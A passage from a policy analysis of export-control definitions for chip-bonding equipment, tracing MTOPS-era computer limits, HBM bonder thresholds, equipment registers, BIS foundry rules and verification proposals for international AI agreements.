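The United States began controlling computers by performance long before it began controlling AI chips. In 1991, it and its allies adopted composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula combined different kinds of arithmetic into one score and adjusted for the length of the numbers, so a 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds.

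At first, a computer with 195 MTOPS counted as a supercomputer. The government raised that figure to 1,500 in 1994. From 1996, it sorted countries into four groups, and the limits for the group that included China and Russia also depended on the buyer. The table gives the level above which a sale needed a licence. Each date is when the president announced the change, except in the first row, where it is when the rule took effect.

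| Date | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The government kept the limits unchanged for three and a half years, then raised them five times in the next two and a half years. Over those six years, the civilian limit rose 27-fold, equivalent to doubling about every 15 months.

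Ordinary products were the main cause. In 1999, Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4 desktop computer as powerful enough to fall under the export rules for supercomputers. A 1997 law had slowed the government's response by requiring the president to report to Congress and wait 180 days before raising one of the levels. If performance doubles every 15 months, it grows by about 30% in 180 days, so each new level was partly out of date when it took effect. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

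Buyers also got around the limit on each computer by linking many ordinary ones into a cluster, which could do the work of a supercomputer on many problems. In December 2000, Congress's audit agency judged the control system ineffective, partly for this reason. BIS anticipated the same workaround for HBM when it based its limit on bandwidth per unit area.

In 2006, BIS replaced the measure itself. The old formula dated from 1991 and no longer separated specialised supercomputers from machines full of mass-market processors. The new one, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, which matters most in scientific simulation. It also gives more weight to vector processors, a type common in specialised supercomputers that applies one instruction to a long row of numbers:

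adjusted peak performance = weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. If a vector computer and an ordinary one each perform one trillion such operations per second, the vector machine scores 0.9 and the ordinary one 0.3, so the first limit of 0.75 covered only the vector machine. BIS in effect added the type of tool to the formula because speed alone no longer identified the machines it wanted to control.

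That fix has also become outdated. The limit has since risen from 0.75 to 70, and the formula leaves out the arithmetic that AI relies on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers but fewer than 20 trillion on 64-bit ones, and the formula counts only the 64-bit operations. BIS therefore had to create a new processing score for AI chips in 2022. By then China had also built leading machines of its own, including the Sunway TaihuLight, which used processors designed in China and became the world's fastest supercomputer in 2016.

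The record for computers is a worst case for bonders, because bonding accuracy improves slowly. EV Group has advertised the same figure for its most accurate wafer bonder since 2018, and Besi's next hybrid bonder should improve from 100 to 50 nm. A limit on accuracy would therefore need revision far less often than a limit on computing speed. The danger is more that nobody will revise it at all. Computer makers lobbied for a change because they lost sales when their limit fell behind. The ±10 µm limit for die bonders has cost sellers almost nothing, and it has stayed the same for at least 25 years.

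### Named lists age too

A list that names tools doesn't need a new numerical threshold each year, but it can miss a product when the manufacturing process changes. Before 2016, for example, a control on "through-silicon via tools" would have covered the tools Sony used to connect the two chips in a stacked image sensor. Hybrid bonding then replaced those vias, and the same control would not have covered the tools for making the newer, better sensors.

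Even specialists found the change hard to see. TechInsights, a chip teardown firm, first classed Samsung's GM5 sensor as unstacked because it had no through-silicon vias. It found the hybrid bond about a year later, when the sensor appeared in another Google phone (*Samsung Unveils First Imager Featuring Hybrid Bond Technology*).

HBM is safer from this particular change. Two chips bonded face to face can exchange signals directly, but in a stack of 12, signals must pass through the dies in the middle. HBM will therefore need vias even after it adopts hybrid bonding, which is a point in favour of the House bill's choice of via tools. Bonders are a less stable thing to name, and at least three changes of process could leave a list of them incomplete:

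- A list that names only thermocompression bonders could miss machines that just place the dies for SK hynix's oven process, as SemiAnalysis's account of that process suggests.
- Memory makers are considering a mixed design, in which hybrid bonding joins dies into pairs and microbumps join the pairs into a stack. According to Semiconductor Engineering, they see it as a way round the difficulty of hybrid-bonding every layer. A 16-layer stack of this kind would have eight hybrid joints and eight solder joints, counting the one to the base die, so a list with only one type of bonder would cover half of the process.
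- A new JEDEC standard, SPHBM4, keeps the speed of HBM4 but works in standard packages, as Wccftech's *JEDEC Approves SPHBM4 to Break HBM’s Costly Packaging Bottleneck* reports. It uses a quarter as many data lines and runs each one faster. The memory can then sit on an ordinary package substrate, and a control on the bonders that mount chips on silicon interposers would no longer reach that step.

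The bandwidth-density entry would still cover SPHBM4. The stack delivers roughly the same bandwidth from a similar area, so it remains far above the threshold of 2 however the package maker connects it. A definition based on a measured property of the product can stay useful longer than one based on the name of a process, provided the property is the one the government cares about.

Broader names last longer. "Equipment for die or wafer bonding", close to the wording of the US Treasury's investment rule, would have covered every process in the list above, but it would also have covered camera and flash factories from the start.

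### Reviews, moving limits and expiry dates

The simplest remedy is to review the definition on a fixed schedule, such as the annual review that the MATCH Act bills require. A yearly review would have been too slow for computers, whose performance could grow by about three-quarters in a year, but it is frequent enough for bonders. However, the important changes don't happen on a schedule. JEDEC made the decision that kept thermocompression bonders in use, and a reviewer who compared only the accuracy of bonders would have missed it.

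BIS could schedule some reviews for when JEDEC sets new memory standards. According to an industry source cited by DIGITIMES, JEDEC usually settles key standards a year to 18 months before commercial production. BIS took 13 months to close the gap that Nvidia's A800 used, so this notice would be just enough to change a rule before the new memory goes on sale. Officials could do this without secret information if someone followed the committee's work and asked which machines each proposal would require.

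A government can also tie the threshold to the best machine that buyers can already get. Researchers at Stanford University recommended a similar approach for computers in a 1995 study for the US government. They argued that officials should first work out the performance of machines too common to control, because a limit below that level achieves nothing. Grunewald and Akula's similar principle is to follow the best tools that China can make in volume. A rule like this for bonders would release foreign machines from control as Chinese ones caught up, without any new decision.

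A moving limit tied to the best Chinese machine would deal well with Chinese progress, but someone would have to establish how accurate that machine is. Piotech says only that its bonders' accuracy is in the hundred-nanometre range, which could mean 100 nm or several times that. A Chinese toolmaker also has reason to advertise a good figure to investors, and foreign competitors would have reason to accept it, because a better Chinese machine would free their own products from control. Exporters need a specific figure to comply with, so in practice officials would have to review the limit on a schedule, set it by a fixed rule and publish the result.

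Tying the limit to existing machines also leaves the other two problems unsolved. A limit based on Chinese machines doesn't change the fact that a gaming processor needs the same bonder as future HBM. A limit based on the best machine in ordinary use would remove controls on that bonder entirely, since AMD's suppliers already use it. BIS would not have learned from either version that HBM4 no longer needed hybrid bonding.

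Expiry dates force a decision instead of just prompting one. The House versions of the MATCH Act would lapse after five years, but because that date covers the whole law, Congress would have to renew or drop the good definitions together with the bad ones. Separate expiry dates for each entry would avoid this problem. BIS would then have to justify the ±10 µm limit every few years or lose it. Had such a date already been in place, the limit would probably not have lasted so long unexamined.

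The history of US export law gives some reason to doubt that an expiry date would prompt a review. The main statute behind the controls, the Export Administration Act, expired in August 2001. Presidents kept the regulations in force under emergency powers, renewing them every year until Congress passed a replacement in 2018, and the expiry did not lead anyone to re-examine the die-bonder entry. Letting a control lapse also carries a risk, because a bonder bought during even a short gap can be used to stack memory for years after the control returns.

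## What tracking does each kind of definition permit?

A bonder that reaches a buyer during a gap in the controls would worry officials less if they knew where it was and what it was making. To follow a machine after its sale, a government needs:

- a record of the sale, showing the model, the seller and the buyer
- a serial number that distinguishes the machine from others of the same model
- the address where it stands
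- notice when its owner sells or moves it
- a way to check that it is still there

### What a licence requirement supplies

A US licence requirement supplies the record of sale and an address, but only part of the rest.

| What tracking needs | What a licence requirement supplies | What further rules would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Record of sale | Buyer, end user, model and quantity | Reports of sales that need no licence |
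| Serial number | Nothing, unless BIS makes it a condition of the licence | A duty to report serial numbers |
| Known site | The end user's address at the time of sale | Updates after delivery |
| Notice of resale or movement | An application before the machine changes hands, if the owner obeys the law | Notice of moves between one owner's sites |
| Way to check | Powers to examine records and request visits | Inventory lists, and the host country's consent to visits |

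Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a similar weakness in the controls on AI chips. Licence applications and export filings give BIS the quantities and end users of past shipments, but do not show what is at a site now. US rules require companies to keep transaction records, but not inventory logs. BIS does require such logs from data centres it has approved in advance as "validated end users", which also report twice a year. It could impose a similar requirement on packaging plants.

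The duty to ask permission passes to each new owner, including foreign ones. The original seller is responsible for a later sale only if it knew that the buyer planned to divert the goods or ignored warning signs. BIS therefore has to learn of an illegal resale from the people with the most reason to hide it. An owner usually needs no new permission to move a machine between two of its own plants in the same country, because US rules define a transfer within a country as a change of end user or end use.

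This process never starts for most bonders. An ordinary Chinese buyer generally needs no licence for a machine in 3B991, so nobody files an application.

A government could also track machines without licensing them, by letting companies sell them freely and requiring only that they report each sale. A broad definition does much less harm in such a register than in a ban, because the camera factory still gets its bonder and the seller just fills in a form.

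### Counting bonders by name and by threshold

If a register covers a named type of tool, the supplier can count all its shipments of that tool without testing any machines. If the register instead covers only machines above a technical threshold, the count depends on how the supplier classifies each model. A maker that understates its bonder's accuracy to escape a control also keeps the machine out of the register. Officials would then have no entry to audit, and upgrading the machine after installation would not create one.

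An example shows how much this can matter. The figures are invented. Suppose that a country has 200 bonders, of which 50 stack memory:

| Type of bonder (invented figures) | Number | Rated accuracy | Stacks memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flip-chip | 120 | 4 µm | No |
| Thermocompression | 30 | 2 µm | Yes |
| Thermocompression, with a cautious rating | 10 | 2.6 µm | Yes |
| Placement only, for mass reflow | 10 | 3 µm | Yes |
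| Optical-module | 25 | 0.5 µm | No |
| Hybrid, for camera sensors | 5 | 0.1 µm | No |

Three registers with complete reporting would contain the following:

| What the register covers | Machines listed | Memory bonders listed | Memory bonders missing | Other machines listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonders accurate to 2.5 µm or finer | 60 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| "Thermocompression and hybrid bonders" | 45 | 40 | 10 | 5 |
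| "Die and wafer bonders" | 200 | 50 | 0 | 150 |

Half of the 60 entries in the accuracy register are machines for optics and camera sensors, even though the total looks close to the true number of memory bonders. The narrow name does better but still leaves out the machines that only place dies for the kind of process SK hynix uses. The broad name leaves out nothing, but it also includes 150 entries that have no link to memory.

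Officials can reduce that burden by recording each machine's rated accuracy in the broad register. They can then filter the list by any threshold, including one chosen years later. A register that began with a threshold can't be expanded this way, because it has no data on the machines below it. The column for what each machine makes is harder to fill in, since only the owner knows, and a bonder can be switched to a different product.

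In practice, reporting would be incomplete. Suppose the register covers only new sales by participating makers after the scheme begins. Of the 50 memory bonders, 18 were already in place, 6 came from a maker outside the scheme and 4 arrived second-hand. The remaining 22 are 12 of the thermocompression machines rated at 2 µm, 6 of those rated at 2.6 µm and 4 of the placement-only machines. The accuracy register would now list 12 memory bonders, the narrow-name register 18 and the broad-name register 22. The choice of definition still matters, but even the broad name would miss 28 of the 50 machines.

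One reason to count bonders is to estimate how much HBM a country could make. If each bonder places 500 dies an hour for 8,000 hours a year, 12 bonders could in theory place enough dies for 6 million eight-layer stacks a year, and 50 could place enough for 25 million. An estimate based on the accuracy register would be wrong by a factor of about four.

### How an entry becomes a line of data

US exporters file the details of most controlled shipments in the Automated Export System, a database that BIS, the customs service and the Census Bureau can search but the public cannot. Each filing includes a code for the type of licence or exception that the exporter is using. When BIS created the exception for less advanced HBM, it also created the code C71. According to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71*, exporters may use this code only with entry 3A090.c. A filing that pairs it with any other entry gets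 a fatal error, so the software enforces part of the definition before the goods leave.

An analyst can therefore find every shipment under the exception with one search. But C71 marks only those shipments. A stack of HBM3E is too dense to qualify, so an exporter with an individual licence for it would use a different code, and the analyst would have to search for 3A090.c instead. Both searches also cover only shipments from the US. When SK hynix or Samsung ships memory from South Korea to China, nobody files anything in the American system, even if the sale needs a US licence.

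Bonders have no comparable label. US exporters must report the ECCN of listed goods they send to China, even if the sale needs no licence, but a filing marked 3B991 could be for a die bonder, a grinder or a simple etcher. BIS could fix this by giving bonders their own entry or code, whether it defined them by name or by accuracy. This would again cover only machines exported from the United States, and the leading bonder makers ship mostly from Asia and Europe.

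Every trading country has customs codes, but they are too coarse to track controlled packaging equipment. The Harmonized System, the international list that customs authorities use to classify goods, puts chip-making machines under heading 8486. Subheading 8486.40 combines machines for assembling chips with machines for making or repairing masks and for handling wafers. It does not distinguish a thermocompression bonder from a bonder that attaches ordinary chips to a frame, and a customs officer could arguably put a wafer bonder under a different subheading, 8486.20, which covers etchers. Countries may add their own digits to the codes, but customs officers have no practical way to check a property such as placement accuracy at a port.

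Prices also don't establish which types of bonder a country imported. Flip-chip bonders cost about $450,000, advanced thermocompression bonders about $1.25 million and Besi's hybrid bonders about $4.3 million. A country that imports 100 machines under one code for roughly $84 million could have bought 50 flip-chip and 50 thermocompression bonders ($85 million) or 90 flip-chip and 10 hybrid bonders ($83.5 million).

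### Following the product through the packaging plant

Governments can also track what a packaging plant makes instead of the machines it owns. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) took this approach in its January 2025 rule for chip foundries. If a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made with a 16/14 nm process or anything finer, BIS presumes that it is a controlled AI chip for data centres. The company can overcome the presumption in three ways:

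- The chip's designer is on a list that BIS has approved, or has a temporary "authorised" status, and vouches for the chip's performance.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other restricted countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved makes the same attestation.

BIS initially approved 24 packaging companies, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC. If the package contains no HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029; the January 2025 text gives no higher figure for 2028. An earlier warning sign combined 50 billion transistors with HBM, but BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed its performance limits.

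The company calculates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each advanced logic die by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. A 200 mm² die at 100 million transistors per mm² has 20 billion transistors. The foundry that makes it sees a chip below the limit, but the packaging company that puts two of them together sees 40 billion. The total becomes visible at packaging, which is why BIS wanted an attestation from the company that does the packaging.

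Packaging companies attest to a number for a particular chip, but the regular reports come from foundries. Each quarter, a foundry must give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the names of its authorised designers, a completed vetting form for each, and the products and quantities it sold them. BIS requires this of foundries because only a few can make such chips. Foundries stop reporting on a designer once it moves to the approved list. A packaging company that applies to join the approved list must keep records and agree to visits by US officials, but it does not have to declare which bonders it owns.

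The same rule identifies the sites that matter for machine controls by what they make. It extended the footnote 5 rule on foreign-made equipment to factories in China and other restricted countries that make advanced chips, even if BIS has never listed the company. A DRAM factory is covered if its dies have more than 3,000 through-silicon vias each, or if they exceed either of two density limits. The rule applies only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, what the factory makes. This links a bonder to a type of factory without setting a threshold for the bonder's own performance, although the exemptions for sellers in allied countries still apply.

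In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed two of the three routes for many designers. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that attestations by foundries and packaging companies no longer count if the designer or its ultimate parent is in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China and Russia, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers can now use only the route through an approved or authorised designer. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the aim is to give the US government oversight of companies that use advanced production in third countries. According to 이, the purpose is to stop Chinese-funded companies in South-East Asia from splitting a design into chips below the transistor limit and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries.

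Buyers could also design around the transistor limit, so BIS began looking at who the designer is. TSMC has done the same in its own checks, according to two people who spoke to Reuters (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). It told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer has a US licence, and to look more closely at customers' owners, packaging providers and shipping routes. Chinese designers can generally still order 28 nm and 40 nm chips if these use neither HBM nor advanced packaging.

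The change replaces attestations with licence applications, so BIS will learn more about each order that a designer still wants to place, but nothing about orders that move to Chinese foundries and packaging plants. Product tracking in general depends on companies being willing to report, and a memory maker in China that stacks its own HBM has no duty to report to BIS. A record of the bonders it bought would still give some idea of its capacity.

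### What the verification papers propose

Researchers who study how to verify international AI agreements have mostly written about tracking chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists measures that governments might need to stop or restrict AI development. The manufacturing measures include watching for new chip factories, inspecting existing ones and restricting access to equipment, such as the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns and that only ASML makes. The list includes no measure specific to packaging tools and no register of machines. Barnett and colleagues rate the tracking of chip shipments as ready to use, but say that restricting equipment would still take significant effort. They also want the tracking of AI hardware to begin soon because delay will make it harder.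 The same reasoning applies to bonders, because any machine sold before a register begins would have to be found later.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include a registry of where chips are and six include tracking of chip production, but only two include export controls on equipment for chip factories. The comparison has no category for a register of manufacturing machines. The paper does discuss packaging, both as a stage at which inspectors would follow each chip and as a bottleneck, because TSMC dominates the packaging of leading AI chips and few companies make HBM. The regime it describes would monitor packaging and HBM plants, or stop production in them, without keeping a list of the tools inside.

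They do see a use for tracking chip-making equipment. If dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, a smaller and simpler factory could make enough chips, and somebody might build one in secret. Equipment records would make that harder. But they expect hidden data centres to become impossible to find before hidden factories become a serious problem, so they treat equipment tracking as a later addition.

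That order of priorities may suit lithography better than packaging. A plant with a few dozen bonders is much smaller than a chip factory and should be easier to hide. But it can't make HBM without DRAM dies, which come from large factories that are hard to conceal. A register of bonders would therefore be more useful for checking a known memory maker's declared output than for discovering an unknown maker.

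Such a register would also be short. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, while ASMPT's thermocompression bonders in mass production number in the hundreds. Inspectors could plausibly visit a large share of the machines, even with those from other makers included.

Some of the methods Avellar and Grunewald discuss for checking on chips would also work for bonders. An auditor could pick a random sample of machines and trace each through invoices, shipping documents and the receiving plant's records. They rate this method as weak on its own, because companies can forge documents and hide behind complicated ownership. On-site inspection is much stronger but expensive and intrusive. Random recall, in which a buyer must send back a chip at short notice, is impractical for a machine that takes weeks to install. Another method estimates a chip's location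 from how quickly it responds to a trusted server, and relies on security features that modern AI chips already have. A bonder would need a comparable component that its owner can't remove.

Even during a visit, inspectors can't rely on serial numbers alone. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working copies of servers with real-looking labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that equipment runs. For a bonder, an inspector could ask the operator to place a few test dies.

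Staffing is another constraint. The US administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would close the gap in resources. They favour checks by exporters and by independent auditors accredited by BIS, although no accreditation system exists yet. Toolmakers could also help, because their engineers see which machines are on site when they visit customers to make repairs. A rule could require toolmakers to report a machine that has disappeared or turned up at an unexpected address.

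### Machines that a sales register would miss

A register that starts with new sales omits every machine already in place. An international agreement could ask each country to declare its existing bonders and compare the answers with the makers' old sales records. Work on AI chips suggests how much this might trace. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, about 78%, to the company that owns them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Bonder makers have fewer customers, which should help. But US rules generally require companies to keep export records for only five years, so a maker may no longer have them for a machine it sold in 2018.

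These older machines are easier to track by name than by a technical threshold. An inspector can read the model from the nameplate and look up what kind of bonder it is. Measuring its current accuracy would require a test under agreed conditions, since parts wear and owners recalibrate, so the figure in an old data sheet may no longer be correct. A named category still needs an agreed list of models, or inspectors in two countries may classify the same machine differently.

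Second-hand sales are harder to track because the maker is not a party to them. A used 3B991 bonder can pass between ordinary Chinese companies without a US licence, and the dealer has no duty to tell anyone. The maker may find out when the new owner asks for spare parts or a software licence, so a government could require makers to report such requests. That rule would miss owners who have their own engineers and grey-market parts. A stronger rule would require the seller to report the transfer and hold it responsible for the machine until it did.

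The largest gap in tracking is equipment from makers outside the scheme, and it remains under either kind of definition. When a Chinese toolmaker sells a bonder to a Chinese memory plant, the bonder never crosses a border, so foreign export law creates no record of the sale. An agreement that included China could require Chinese toolmakers to report their sales too, and inspectors could compare those reports with the machines they find in the plants.
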